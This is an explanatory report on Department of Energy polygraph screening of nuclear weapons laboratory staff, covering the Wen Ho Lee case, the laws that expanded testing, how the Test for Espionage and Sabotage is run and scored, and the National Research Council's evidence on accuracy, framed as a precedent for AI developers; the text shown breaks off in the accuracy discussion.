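# Polygraph screening at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and what it implies for AI developers

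## Why nuclear weapons scientists were given polygraph tests

Between 1999 and 2006 the US Department of Energy used polygraph ("lie detector") tests to screen people who worked with nuclear weapons secrets. The department tested them because of their jobs; most already held security clearances and had done nothing to draw suspicion. The programme followed reports that China had stolen warhead designs, and an investigation of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Companies that build advanced AI also depend on scientists who could do great damage by misusing their access, so they can study this precedent before adopting any testing of their own.

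### The test, the laboratories and the law

A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin (which rises with sweating) while a person answers yes-or-no questions. It does not detect lies; the examiner infers deception when relevant questions, which ask about the conduct of interest, draw stronger reactions than comparison questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (updated 2009). The Energy Department's regulations, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), also counted the interview before the test and the discussion after it as parts of the examination.

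Investigators use polygraphs for both specific-incident tests and screening. In a specific-incident test, the examiner asks about one known event, such as the theft of a particular document, and the person being tested knows what the question refers to. In a screening test, the examiner has no particular event to investigate and asks applicants or employees something general, such as whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. An honest physicist may then wonder whether a careless remark at a conference years ago counts. Unless the agency has set clear criteria for what deserves a "yes", neither the physicist nor the examiner may know whether a "no" is truthful. In screening, the agency also uses answers about past conduct to predict what the person will do with its secrets.

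A counterintelligence-scope polygraph test asks about espionage, sabotage, terrorism, unauthorized disclosure of classified information and unauthorized foreign contacts, while a lifestyle-scope test asks about private conduct such as drug use, crime and money. The Energy Department chose the counterintelligence scope and added one topic, deliberate damage to or malicious misuse of government information or defence systems. Its rule barred examiners from asking about a person's thoughts or beliefs, or about conduct unrelated to counterintelligence.

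Three laboratories design the weapons and maintain the stockpile: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California, where Sandia has a second site. Los Alamos alone was responsible for about 85 percent of the US arsenal, according to the *Indictment* of Lee in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico. The Energy Department funds the laboratories but contractors run them, so the scientists at Los Alamos worked for the University of California. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally barred private employers from screening staff by polygraph, but it exempted government tests of Energy Department contractors engaged in atomic energy defence work. This allowed the department to test the scientists. Until 1999 the department had used the polygraph only to investigate specific events. For everyday security it relied on background checks, periodic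 reinvestigation, monitoring of financial records and restrictions on publishing, with drug tests and medical assessments for some employees.

### The Wen Ho Lee case

The fullest account of the case is the Department of Justice's *Final Report of the Attorney General's Review Team* (2000), usually called the Bellows Report after Randy Bellows, the federal prosecutor who conducted the review. Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen, had worked since 1980 in X Division, the part of Los Alamos responsible for thermonuclear weapons. The FBI investigated him three times, from 1982 to 1984, in 1994 and 1995, and from 1996 to 1999. He took a polygraph test in January 1984, during the first investigation. The FBI examiner apparently thought the early answers called for more testing, then judged the later answers non-deceptive, and the bureau closed the file.

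The third inquiry began with the suspected loss of classified data on the W88, a US thermonuclear warhead. In 1995 a panel of scientists convened by the Energy Department studied China's nuclear weapons programme and concluded that China had obtained a limited amount of classified American data. The department then ran an administrative inquiry into the possible source, named Lee and his wife Sylvia as "the most logical suspects", and passed the matter to the FBI in 1996. The Department of Justice reviewers later concluded that department officials had made misleading statements in that inquiry, which encouraged the FBI to investigate only the Lees. They rejected the allegation that the Lees were chosen because of racial bias. They criticised the FBI just as strongly for giving the case few people and a low priority for most of three years.

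Lee kept his access to weapons secrets all this time. In August 1997 the FBI's director told the Energy Department that it need not leave Lee in place for the investigation, but the department did nothing. That changed after Edward Curran, an FBI veteran, took over the department's new counterintelligence office in April 1998. Curran had believed that Lee worked on old computer codes. At a briefing for the Cox Committee, a House committee investigating Chinese acquisition of American weapons technology, he learned that Lee had access to current codes and the division's vault of classified documents. Curran and the new Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, wanted Lee out before the committee reported. They planned to have him interviewed and given a polygraph test as soon as he returned from a trip to Taiwan. Curran told the Department of Justice reviewers that the interview was to be "very shallow",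 a pretext for removing Lee.

The test took place on 23 December 1998. Although this was an open FBI espionage case, the FBI let the department go ahead with examiners from Wackenhut, a private security firm under contract. The examiner asked four relevant questions: whether Lee had committed espionage against the United States, whether he had given classified weapons data to any unauthorized person, whether he had had contact with anyone in order to commit espionage, and whether he had had personal contact with anyone he knew to have committed espionage. Lee answered no to all four. An FBI supervisor in Albuquerque later objected that "espionage", which appeared in three of the questions, was a legal term and confusing in a polygraph question. The National Research Council committee noted that these were generic questions of the kind used in screening, although the investigators had a particular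 suspect and at times particular meetings in mind.

Before the test began, Lee told his interviewers about one such meeting, which he had never reported. According to his own later account and a book on the case by two journalists, two Chinese weapons scientists had visited his Beijing hotel room in 1988, and one of them asked about the detonation system of the W88's first stage. Lee said he replied that he did not know the answer.

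Examiners disagreed about the charts from that day. The Wackenhut examiners concluded that Lee was not deceptive. They told the FBI agents waiting at the laboratory that he "blew it away", and one agent came away thinking that the bureau was investigating the wrong man. In January the manager of the department's own polygraph programme reviewed the case. He wrote to Curran that he had no doubt about Lee's answers on committing espionage and passing weapons data, but that Lee's answers about contacts bothered him, and he recommended a retest on that issue. (He later disputed, before the National Research Council committee, the statement that he had wanted Lee called back.) In a formal report, however, he wrote that the original opinion "could not be duplicated or substantiated" and that he could give no opinion on any of the relevant questions. On 2 February 1999 the FBI's polygraph unit,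 which had only just received the charts, found that Lee "did not pass". Its chief described the answers as "inconclusive if not deceptive", but noted that the unit could not officially evaluate a test it had not controlled.

A fourth set of readings appeared a year later in CBS News' *Lee Polygraph Scores*, which reproduced score sheets from the December test, one each by the original examiner, a supervisor and a quality control reviewer. All three had circled "no significant response", the department's term for a pass. On the scale they used, a total above +3 counts as truthful, below −3 as deceptive, and anything between as inconclusive. The National Research Council committee declined to choose between the accounts because nobody could do so without the physiological tracings.

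Lee lost his access even though he passed the polygraph, because Curran had never meant the result to decide it. According to the indictment, Lee was transferred out of X Division on the day of the test, and according to the Department of Justice reviewers, his access was suspended the next day. But the pass nearly ended the investigation. The FBI's Albuquerque office took a month to collect the charts from an Energy Department office in the same city. On 22 January 1999, before any FBI specialist had seen the charts, the Albuquerque office wrote to headquarters that Lee did not appear to be the person who had passed on the W88 information, and cited the polygraph among its reasons. On 2 February, while arranging Lee's return to X Division, Curran called the FBI to ask whether there was anything he should know. An official told him there was not, then called back two hours later to say that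 Lee had failed.

The FBI tested Lee itself on 10 February. Its examiner judged his answers deceptive on two questions and inconclusive on the other two. The wording of the questions remains classified, but the two journalists reported that one asked whether he had given two named weapons codes to an unauthorized person. Lee's admissions in the interview around this test persuaded the FBI that it needed to interview him at length and in detail. It did so on 5 March, and at the start of that interview Lee signed forms consenting to a search of his office. Two days later agents interrogated him again, and this time they reminded him that the government had electrocuted the Rosenbergs, the couple convicted in the atomic espionage case of the early 1950s. Los Alamos dismissed him on 8 March 1999.

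The search turned up misconduct that neither the department nor the FBI had suspected. Lee had moved files of weapons design codes and data from the laboratory's secure computer network to its open one and copied them to portable tapes. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 felony counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He stayed in jail without bail until September 2000, when he pleaded guilty to a single count of unlawfully retaining national defence information. The judge rebuked the government in open court. The Nation's *No Defense*, an opinion piece by a journalist who was there, quotes the judge's warning that abuse of executive power "can be devastating to our citizens". In the Department of Justice's *Statement for the Record*, officials answered that they stood by every count. Prosecutors labelled most of the files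 secret, but the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on the suspected thefts, describes the information as not classified at the time.

The Lee case is weaker evidence about polygraph testing than its fame suggests. No court or inquiry has established whether Lee gave the W88 design to anyone, so it is unknown which reading of the December charts was correct. The Bellows reviewers called the Wackenhut reading a misinterpretation, but their only evidence for this was the opinions of other examiners. The February examination helped the FBI, mainly through what Lee said in the interview, and the conversation that followed led to the consent to search. But the reviewers also found that the FBI could lawfully have searched Lee's computer files from 1996 or even earlier. Doing so would have exposed the copying without a polygraph, and might have prevented the last of it in 1997.

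### From 800 people to 20,000

The plan to screen the laboratories was older than the public scandal. In February 1998, ten months before the Wackenhut examiners tested Lee, President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61, a classified order to strengthen the department's counterintelligence. He asked the department to consider several measures, including polygraph screening, financial disclosure and the reporting of foreign travel. The Lee case added political pressure, and the National Research Council committee credited the case with leading Congress to make the tests compulsory.

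The department began on 17 March 1999, nine days after Lee's dismissal, with an internal notice requiring tests for certain sensitive positions. Cumming (2003), an earlier edition of *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, estimated that the notice affected 800 people. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 edition includes contractor staff in the 800, but officials in the department's *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999) describe the notice as applying only to federal employees. If so, it left out most of the scientists, who worked for contractors. On 18 August 1999 the department proposed a rule that included them, covering all federal and contractor staff with access to its most sensitive information, which raised the expected number of people affected to about 3,000.

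Department officials gave three reasons for testing. They expected it to deter unauthorized disclosures and to reveal them early enough to limit the damage. It would also let the department grant interim clearances faster. Finally, employees under suspicion could ask for a test to clear their names.

By then Congress was losing patience with the Department of Energy. In May 1999 the Cox Committee had reported that China stole classified information on the W88 and six other warheads, and in June the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy". On 5 October Congress's National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000 (Public Law 106-65) became law. Section 3154 made polygraph testing a legal requirement rather than the secretary's decision. People had to take a counterintelligence polygraph examination before entering a "high-risk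 program", and another at least every five years to stay in it. The head of counterintelligence could order extra tests at any time. High-risk programmes were defined as Special Access Programs, which protect particular classes of secret with extra controls, and the Personnel Security and Assurance Programs. The law also required the department to write procedures for dealing with false positives (truthful people whom the test flags), and barred it from punishing anyone for a physiological reaction alone without first making reasonable efforts to check the answer by other means.

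The mandate covered an estimated 13,000 people according to the Congressional Research Service, or 15,000 according to *Energy Dept. Polygraph Program Expanded* (Pincus, 2000), a *Washington Post* report. Most of those added were people whose work had little to do with research, including guards and truck drivers who handled nuclear materials.

Congress passed the law while the department was still taking public comment on its August proposal. Scientists were objecting, in writing and at hearings at the three laboratories, that the test had no scientific validity. The department's lawyers concluded that the law no longer allowed it to accept any argument against having a programme at all, however strong the evidence on accuracy. The department answered narrower points about medication and the sensors, and changed little.

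The department published the final rule on 17 December 1999, and it took effect on 18 January 2000. The rule reached well beyond the two programmes in the statute, to eight categories of position:

1. counterintelligence work, or access to counterintelligence sources and methods;
2. intelligence work, or access to intelligence sources and methods;
3. access to information in Special Access Programs outside intelligence;
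4. positions in the Personnel Security Assurance Program;
5. positions in the Personnel Assurance Program, which checks that people assigned to nuclear explosive duties are mentally and physically fit for them;
6. access to specially designated information on how nuclear weapons are designed and operated, and on the features that control their use;
7. inspection and assessment posts in the Office of Independent Oversight and Performance Assurance;
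8. posts in the Office of Security and Emergency Operations.

The rule also provided for testing people who sought fast interim clearances and people who asked for a test to respond to suspicions about them.

The number of people eligible for testing differed from the number to be tested, which accounts for some of the confusion over numbers. Four days before the rule appeared, Richardson announced that testing about 800 people would meet the department's needs. Pincus reported that he hoped to test 800 laboratory employees immediately and 2,200 others later, for the same total of 3,000 as the August proposal. The Congressional Research Service instead describes a cut, which it attributes to protests by laboratory employees. Congress had required far more than 800 tests, and Richardson said he would seek legislation to close the gap.

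Congress expanded polygraph testing in section 3135 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001, enacted on 30 October 2000 as Public Law 106-398. The act added everyone in the Department of Energy's programmes with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which is highly classified intelligence such as the product of electronic intercepts. McSlarrow, then deputy secretary, told a Senate committee in *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy* (2003) that the act also wrote the categories in the department's own rule into the statutory mandate. Pincus counted 5,000 additional people, for a total near 20,000, and later estimates of the number potentially subject to testing were higher. Richardson could waive tests, but only for 120 days at a time per person and only after submitting his criteria to House and Senate committees. Congress also required questions about malicious misuse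 of government information systems, apparently with Lee's downloads in mind.

The expansion required polygraphs for Energy Department employees with intelligence access, although State Department employees with the same kind of access did not have to take them, and neither did most of their counterparts at the Pentagon. The Energy Department also had to test more than 3,000 new guards and drivers before they could start work, even though they had already been through full background investigations and drug tests. A senior official told Pincus that this delayed the testing of scientists because the department had a limited number of examiners. He expected the whole programme to take five years.

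Doubts were growing in Congress too, mostly among senators from New Mexico, home of two of the laboratories. Pete Domenici, a Republican, said he was dismayed that the negotiators of the final bill had added the new requirements. In July 2001 he and his Democratic colleague Jeff Bingaman introduced *S. 1276* (2001), a bill to replace the 1999 mandate. Bingaman told Congress that the expansion had been "overzealous action" and that it assumed the polygraph was an effective and reliable way to reveal spies. The senators also warned that mass testing without confidence in its scientific validity could make it hard to recruit and keep scientists. The department had already contracted with the National Academy of Sciences in November 2000 to review the evidence on polygraph accuracy.

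Much of the bill survived as section 3152 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2002, enacted on 28 December 2001. Congress ordered a new counterintelligence polygraph programme to minimize the potential for disclosure of classified information. The secretary had to propose rules within six months of receiving the academy's review and take its findings into account, but Congress left open how much weight to give them. The Senate had wanted to replace the 1999 mandate with an interim programme. The negotiators agreed to repeal the mandate only after the secretary certified that a new rule was fully in place, according to Congress' *Conference Report on S. 1438, National Defense Authorization Act*. The department therefore had to keep testing under the old law while the academy's committee reviewed the evidence.

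## How a screening examination is run and scored

A screening examination at the Energy Department took about two and a half hours when nothing needed further questioning. The sensors recorded for only a few minutes at a time. The examiner and the employee spent most of the visit talking, and the National Research Council committee thought it misleading to call the examination a purely physiological measurement.

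The department's examiners all trained at the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, or in courses it approved, and then served at least six months under a certified examiner. The institute also developed the Test for Espionage and Sabotage (TES), the question format that the department's examiners normally used first. They could choose another format if the opening interview gave them reason to.

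### Consent and the pretest interview

Employees learned of the test by telephone and then by letter, at least ten working days ahead. The Department of Energy had first proposed 48 hours' notice but lengthened it after employees complained. Employees could consult a lawyer at their own expense, but the lawyer could not enter the examination room because officials thought a third person would be distracting. A senior examiner watched over closed-circuit television, and a camera recorded the whole session. The test centre could excuse people whose medical treatment or medication ruled out a test.

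The employee first signed a consent form stating that nobody had used threats or promises to obtain the signature, and signed again at the end to confirm that they had taken the test freely. The examiner explained the privilege against self-incrimination. An employee could stop at any point, but the department treated stopping as a refusal, and people who refused could lose access to the work that required the test.

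The examiner then explained the instrument and went through every question on the test. The employee answered each one aloud before the test began. This let them agree on what the questions meant, and it removed surprise, which can itself cause a physical reaction.

The questions could cover only six topics, the five of a counterintelligence-scope test and one the department added on damaging or misusing government systems (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Typical relevant questions were "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?" and "Have you had any unauthorized foreign contact?" The standard TES has relevant questions on espionage, sabotage, disclosure and foreign contacts, but none specifically on terrorism or the misuse of systems. Examiners could adapt the wording to each person. Officials defended this by arguing that fixed wording would confuse some people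 and leave more issues unresolved.

The TES also included a demonstration, which its designers described in the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute's *A Comparison of Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates* (1995). In demonstrations of this kind, the employee is connected to the polygraph, picks a number, and answers "no" as the examiner asks about each of several numbers. One of those answers is a lie, and the examiner points out the reaction to it on the chart. Examiners tell the employee that the exercise lets them adjust the equipment and check that the employee's body responds to lying. According to the National Research Council committee, its main purpose is to persuade people that the polygraph can tell whether they are lying. To make sure the demonstration works, some examiners have learned the number in advance, for instance by using a stacked deck of cards.

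Examiners want people to believe that the polygraph works, because that belief should make liars much more afraid of the relevant questions than truthful people are. Many of the laboratories' scientists had already told the Department of Energy that they did not trust it.

### The charts and the questions

The examiner placed one flexible tube around the employee's upper chest and another around the abdomen to record breathing. Two metal plates on the fingers of one hand picked up changes in skin conductance, and a blood pressure cuff went around the upper arm. The employee had to answer with an unemotional "yes" or "no". Each run of questions lasted four to seven minutes and produced one chart, and the examiner deflated the cuff between runs so the employee could rest.

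In the TES the examiner asks thirteen questions in a fixed order, about 25 seconds apart, so a run takes about five and a half minutes. Two neutral questions come first. The examiner then asks whether the employee intends to answer the security questions truthfully, and does not score the reaction. In the remaining ten questions, comparison questions (C) alternate with pairs of relevant questions (R):

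C1, R1, R2, C2, R1, R2, C1, R1, R2, C2

Each relevant question comes up three times. If the employee moves or there is a noise during a reaction, the examiner cannot score that reaction and must run a shortened series to replace it.

Each run covers two topics. The examiner finishes a run and any discussion of it before introducing the questions on the next two topics, reviewing them with the employee and starting again. The designers suspected that older screening tests, which put four topics into one series, had divided people's attention and weakened their reactions.

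The TES is a directed-lie test, in which the examiner tells the employee to lie in answer to the comparison questions. The examiner might ask, "Have you ever violated a minor traffic law?" The employee admits to having done so and thinks of a particular occasion, without describing it. The examiner then tells the employee to remember that occasion during the test and answer "no".

Older formats used probable-lie questions, such as whether the person had ever stolen a small object from work. The examiner steered the person into denying something that almost everybody has done, without explaining why. This took skill, because the examiner had to make the question worrying, but not too worrying. Some people found the questions intrusive or embarrassing, and they could lose their effect when an agency tested the same person repeatedly. Directed-lie questions avoid most of these difficulties,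 and examiners can ask them the same way every time.

### Why examiners read a stronger reaction as deception

According to one common theory of the polygraph, lying causes psychological arousal, which changes a person's breathing, circulation and sweating, and the instrument records those changes. Fear, embarrassment and surprise can produce the same changes, so a racing pulse means little by itself. Examiners therefore compare reactions to different questions within one session. They expect a liar to react more strongly to the relevant questions and a truthful person to react more strongly to the comparison questions. The Department of Energy used the same reasoning to answer commenters who worried about medication and illness, arguing that these would affect reactions to every question alike and leave the differences intact.

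The choice of comparison questions matters because they are meant to give truthful people something to react to other than the relevant questions. In the oldest polygraph format, which the National Security Agency was still using for screening when the National Research Council committee reported, examiners compare relevant questions with neutral ones such as "Is today Friday?" Almost anyone would react more to a question about spying than to one about the day of the week.

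The TES designers relied on mental effort to make a truthful person react more to a lie ordered by the examiner than to a question about espionage. Recalling a specific incident and then denying it takes concentration, which produces a bodily response. The designers claimed only that the test measures which questions held more of the person's attention, and so mattered more to that person, not that it detects lies. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute considered deception the most probable reason for a relevant question to matter, but warned examiners to be cautious about inferring the reason. Examiners therefore report a "significant response" rather than "deception".

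A truthful scientist might well find the espionage question more significant than the traffic question, because only the espionage question puts the scientist's career at risk. The designers expected the examiner to find and remove such worries in the pretest interview and, if the employee reacted anyway, to find out why.

A concealed information test, also known as a guilty knowledge test, avoids this difficulty. Suppose a burglar got into a house through the bathroom window and the police have not made this public. The examiner asks a suspect whether the burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. A suspect who knows the answer should react most to the bathroom window. An innocent suspect may be terrified, but doesn't know which answer is correct and so has no reason to react to it more than to the others.

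Several commenters asked the Energy Department to use the concealed information format. Officials declined because they considered the comparison question format more standardized and easier to apply to a diverse population. The National Research Council committee gave a more basic reason. The examiner must know details of a real event that only investigators and participants could know, and routine screening, which asks whether someone has ever committed espionage, involves no such event. The committee saw one possible exception, in which investigators screen a large group for links to a known terrorist organization and can ask about its leaders or the places where it operates.

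### Scoring and review

The examiner scores a TES chart by comparing the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a nearby comparison question. Breathing, skin conductance and cardiovascular activity are each scored on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The score is positive if the comparison question drew the stronger reaction and negative if the relevant question did. The examiner then adds up the scores from the three repetitions to get a total for each of the two relevant questions.

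Under the rule the designers adopted, a person passes a run with a positive total on each question and a combined total of at least +4. A total of −3 or lower on either question counts as a significant response, and so does −2 on both. Any other combination is inconclusive. Someone with totals of +2 and +3 passes, someone with +6 and −3 fails, and someone with +7 and 0 gets an inconclusive result. The other thresholds the institute tried were more accurate with guilty volunteers but less accurate with innocent ones, or the reverse.

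In a second experiment, reported in the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute's *Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates* (1995), examiners handled an inconclusive chart in two steps. They first rescored the opening pair of relevant questions against the second comparison question alone. People usually react less to that question than to the first comparison question, so rescoring could lower a total but would seldom raise it. If the chart was still inconclusive, the examiner discussed the questions with the person and repeated the run.

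The rule takes both questions together because people do not always react to the question they are lying about. In its first experiment, the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute had volunteers commit a mock crime, such as stealing a classified document or meeting a foreign agent. Of 32 volunteers caught by examiners using older screening formats, 41 percent did not react most strongly to the question about their own crime. Those who had committed mock espionage usually reacted more to the question about disclosing classified material than to the one about espionage. An examiner who sees a reaction to the sabotage question therefore has little reason to confine the follow-up interview to sabotage.

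At the Energy Department the examiner then gave one of three opinions:

- **No significant response:** the examiner saw no significant reactions to the relevant questions.
- **Significant response:** the examiner saw such reactions, and further testing, interviewing or investigation would follow.
- **No opinion:** the data were not good enough to support either of the other opinions.

Four people evaluated the data: the examiner who gave the test, a fellow examiner, a supervisor and a quality control reviewer. They finished the same day if they could. An employee who appeared to have passed went home knowing the result still had to go through final quality control. After a significant response, the examiner usually asked more questions and might run another test on a single topic.

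Four reviewers can catch careless scoring. In the institute's first experiment, scorers who saw only the charts reached the same decision as the original examiner in 89 percent of TES cases. But reviewers may agree about the size of a reaction and all be wrong about its cause. The contractor's three reviewers agreed about Lee's charts, but the FBI's specialists disagreed with them.

### Where the procedure goes wrong in screening

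Vague screening questions can affect the charts. The National Research Council committee gave the example of two employees who have never passed a secret to anybody. One remembers carrying a badly wrapped classified report outside a secure area for a minute, and reacts when the examiner asks about unauthorized disclosure. The other has done the same thing but does not think of it. Both answer "no", but their charts differ. Vague questions can also protect a guilty person, because someone who has disclosed a secret but does not regard it as a disclosure can answer "no" with a clear conscience.

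The committee thought the Energy Department's written guidelines on what each question covered probably cleared up many of these doubts, but they could not clear up all of them. When the institute's examiners questioned innocent volunteers who had failed the TES, 45 percent gave an explanation that two independent examiners accepted as a good reason for the reaction. These volunteers had to think only about what they had done during one short experiment, not a whole career of conferences, visitors and conversations, as a weapons scientist does.

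Examiners can reword questions to help each employee understand them, so two employees may not take quite the same test. Examiners also form impressions of an employee's honesty during the interview, and the National Research Council committee warned that these impressions could affect how they run the test and read the chart. An examiner who sees a reaction may tell the employee that a topic seems to be a problem and ask for an explanation before recording another chart. This can clear up a misunderstanding, but it may also make the employee more anxious about that topic in the next run.

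Screening also makes the relevant questions more like the comparison questions. In a bank robbery investigation, an innocent suspect knows for certain that the answer to "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" is no. A probable-lie question about ever having stolen anything worries him more, because it is vague and covers his whole life. In screening, a relevant question such as "Have you released classified information to any unauthorized person?" is also vague, so a truthful employee may feel uneasy about both kinds of question, and the difference the examiner is looking for shrinks. Some researchers have argued for this reason that telling liars from truthful people is inherently harder in screening than in the investigation of a known event. Directed-lie questions reduce the overlap because they ask about unrelated matters, such as traffic offences, but the relevant question is still vague.

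The department also had not settled what counted as a successful test. Officials repeatedly told the National Research Council committee that the programme was looking for serious breaches of security, not minor lapses such as leaving a secure computer on or what examiners called "pillow talk". Among the first 2,000 people tested, 85 showed a significant response that led to more charts or a repeat test. All 85 admitted to minor infractions, and the department cleared them. If the programme was looking for serious breaches, all 85 were false positives, unless some were hiding something worse. But examiners seemed to count such admissions as correct detections, and some programme representatives cited the 85 as evidence that the test was highly accurate.

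If the test is meant to detect minor infractions, examiners must also count the infractions of people who passed. Officials and others often told the committee that almost everyone who has held a clearance has committed at least one. By that standard the test would have missed a large share of the other 1,915 people, yet the examiners seemed to treat those passes as correct. The committee suggested interrogating some of the people who passed as if they had failed, and counting their admissions. Without that comparison, the 85 admissions could equally have come from a test that detects rule-breakers or from one that picks people at random for a searching interview.

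## How accurate polygraph tests are

To measure the polygraph's accuracy, researchers have to test people whose truthfulness they know from another source and count how often the examiner is right, because employees' admissions cannot show how accurate it is. The National Research Council committee collected the studies that did this and concluded that tests about a known event separate liars from truthful people far better than guessing, but with frequent errors. It also concluded that hardly anyone had measured how well the polygraph works in screening.

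### Sensitivity, false positives and the accuracy index

An examiner can pass a liar or flag a truthful person, and a single accuracy percentage doesn't show how often each error happens. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive people the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of truthful people it flags. Some researchers instead report specificity, the share of truthful people who pass, so a specificity of 78 percent means a false positive rate of 22 percent.

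Both rates depend on the threshold, the score beyond which a result counts as a failure. Suppose an examiner tests five liars and five truthful people, and gives each a score that rises with the signs of deception. The liars score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and the truthful people score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The examiner can then choose among thresholds such as these:

| Score that counts as a failure | Liars flagged (sensitivity) | Truthful people flagged (false positive rate) |
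|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 5 or more | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 3 or more | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more liars but also flags more truthful people. It doesn't make the test itself better or worse. To compare tests without fixing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the accuracy index, or A, equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person. The ten people in the example make 25 pairs of one liar and one truthful person, and the liar has the higher score in 21 of them, so A is 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.0.

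A is not the percentage of correct results, although people often read it that way. In the example, the examiner judges eight out of ten people correctly with the threshold at 5 and seven out of ten with the threshold at 8, but A is 0.84 in both cases. The percentage also depends on how many of the people tested are lying. If one employee in a thousand were a spy, an agency that passed everybody would be right 99.9 percent of the time. As a rough guide, the National Research Council committee calculated that when a threshold produces the same error rate among liars and truthful people, the share of correct results is 5 to 10 percentage points lower than A. On the same assumptions, an A of 0.86 corresponds to about 78 percent correct in each group.

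Few polygraph studies publish enough data to draw the whole curve. Of the 52 laboratory datasets that the committee used, 34 sorted people into deceptive, inconclusive and truthful, which gives two points on the curve, and 17 gave only one point. The committee fitted a standard curve through these points where it could, and otherwise joined them with straight lines. Straight lines give a smaller area under the curve, and the committee guessed that fitting curves throughout would have raised the median area for the laboratory studies by 0.02 or 0.03.

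### Why a strong reaction may not mean a lie

No bodily response occurs only when a person lies, so an examiner who infers deception from a reaction relies on theory about what else could have caused it. Psychologists have proposed several explanations of why liars react more strongly to relevant questions. The National Research Council committee pointed out that each also predicts strong reactions from some truthful people.

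One theory attributes the reaction to fear of punishment, but a truthful person who expects a false accusation feels that fear too. A second theory treats the reaction as a conditioned response, in which the question revives the emotion of the original act. The question may revive an equally strong emotion in an innocent witness to a violent crime, or in someone who was once falsely accused. A third theory attributes the reaction to a conflict between the liar's habit of answering honestly and the motive to deny. This does not easily explain why people react to questions that they do not answer aloud. Arguing with the examiner over a repeated question could also cause conflict in a truthful person.

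The designers of the TES, the Energy Department's usual question format, justified it with the orienting response, the involuntary shift of attention towards something new or personally important, such as one's own name heard across a noisy party. The committee did not take this justification very seriously because examiners run the test in ways that contradict it. They review the questions with the employee beforehand, which should dull the orienting response, and they choose comparison questions that provoke a reaction, although the theory requires bland ones. The concealed information test fits the theory better. If an examiner in that test asks five questions with five possible answers each, an innocent person has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of reacting most strongly to the correct answer every time.

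Polygraph researchers cannot recruit a sample of active spies, so they have to extrapolate from students and military trainees. Only a well-tested theory of why the polygraph works could show whether those results apply to spies, whereas a doctor can use a test that nobody fully understands if researchers have tried it on similar patients. The committee found no study that had tested the rival theories of the polygraph against one another. Most researchers had varied the questions or the scoring to see what improved accuracy, using measurements available since the 1920s, without asking why the method worked.

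### What the 57 studies found

The National Research Council committee found 217 reports of 194 separate studies. It accepted a study only if the researchers described their procedure well enough for others to repeat it, established the truth independently of the polygraph, tested both guilty and innocent people, and kept scorers from knowing who was who. Experimenters also had to assign volunteers properly to the guilty and innocent groups, and every report had to include enough data to estimate accuracy. Fifty-seven studies met these standards and supplied usable data.

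Even these studies were mostly weak. Committee members rated each one from 1 (best) to 5 on internal validity (how well the design ruled out other explanations of the result) and on salience (how closely it resembled real use). Only 18 percent averaged 2 or better on internal validity, and only 9 percent did on salience. The committee judged that few were as good as the main US science funding agencies normally expect.

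Fifty of the studies took place in laboratories and produced 52 datasets covering 3,099 examinations. In a typical one, some volunteers commit a mock crime and lie about it, and the examiner tries to tell them apart from the rest. Most volunteers were undergraduates, military trainees, other workplace volunteers or people researchers hired through employment agencies. The median dataset had 48 people.

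According to the National Research Council, the median accuracy index (A) was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets ran from 0.81 to 0.91. The committee thought it very implausible that chance or poor design could explain results so consistently above 0.5. But sensitivity varied widely, from 43 to 100 percent among studies that flagged about 10 percent of truthful volunteers, and from roughly 64 to 100 percent among those that flagged about 30 percent.

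The committee looked for the source of this variation and mostly failed to find it. Concealed information tests had a median A of 0.88 and comparison question tests 0.85, a difference too small to be conclusive. Larger and better-designed studies gave about the same results as the others. The results also hardly changed when the committee looked only at the 14 laboratory datasets with better internal validity, which covered 721 tests.

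Accuracy had not improved with time either. In the data in the National Research Council's appendix, the median A fell from 0.94 for the eight datasets reported before 1980 to 0.86 for those from the 1980s and 0.85 for the 30 most recent. This trend does not support the claim, made to the committee by some polygraph professionals, that older studies understated what modern examiners could do.

For the other seven studies, researchers took charts of real criminal cases from the files of police agencies or polygraph examiners and compared the results with confessions or other strong evidence. These studies covered 582 tests, and their values of A ranged from 0.711 to 0.999. The committee considered the median, 0.89, statistically indistinguishable from the laboratory figure. The highest value came from a doctoral dissertation by the president of a polygraph company, who was evaluating a format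 and scoring method he had developed. He reported no errors and seven inconclusive results in 122 tests.

### Why real accuracy is probably lower

Taken at face value, the field studies suggest that the polygraph works about as well on real suspects as on volunteers. The committee thought both the field studies and the studies of volunteers overstate accuracy, for different reasons.

Field researchers usually learn who was guilty from confessions, and the polygraph itself affects who confesses. The National Research Council committee illustrated the problem with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass, a true sensitivity of 67 percent. Police press harder on the suspects who failed, and 30 percent of them (60 people) confess, compared with 10 percent (10 people) of those who passed. A researcher who counts only confirmed cases will see 70 guilty people, 60 of whom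 failed, and will report a sensitivity of 86 percent. If the true sensitivity were 80 percent, the same method would give 92 percent.

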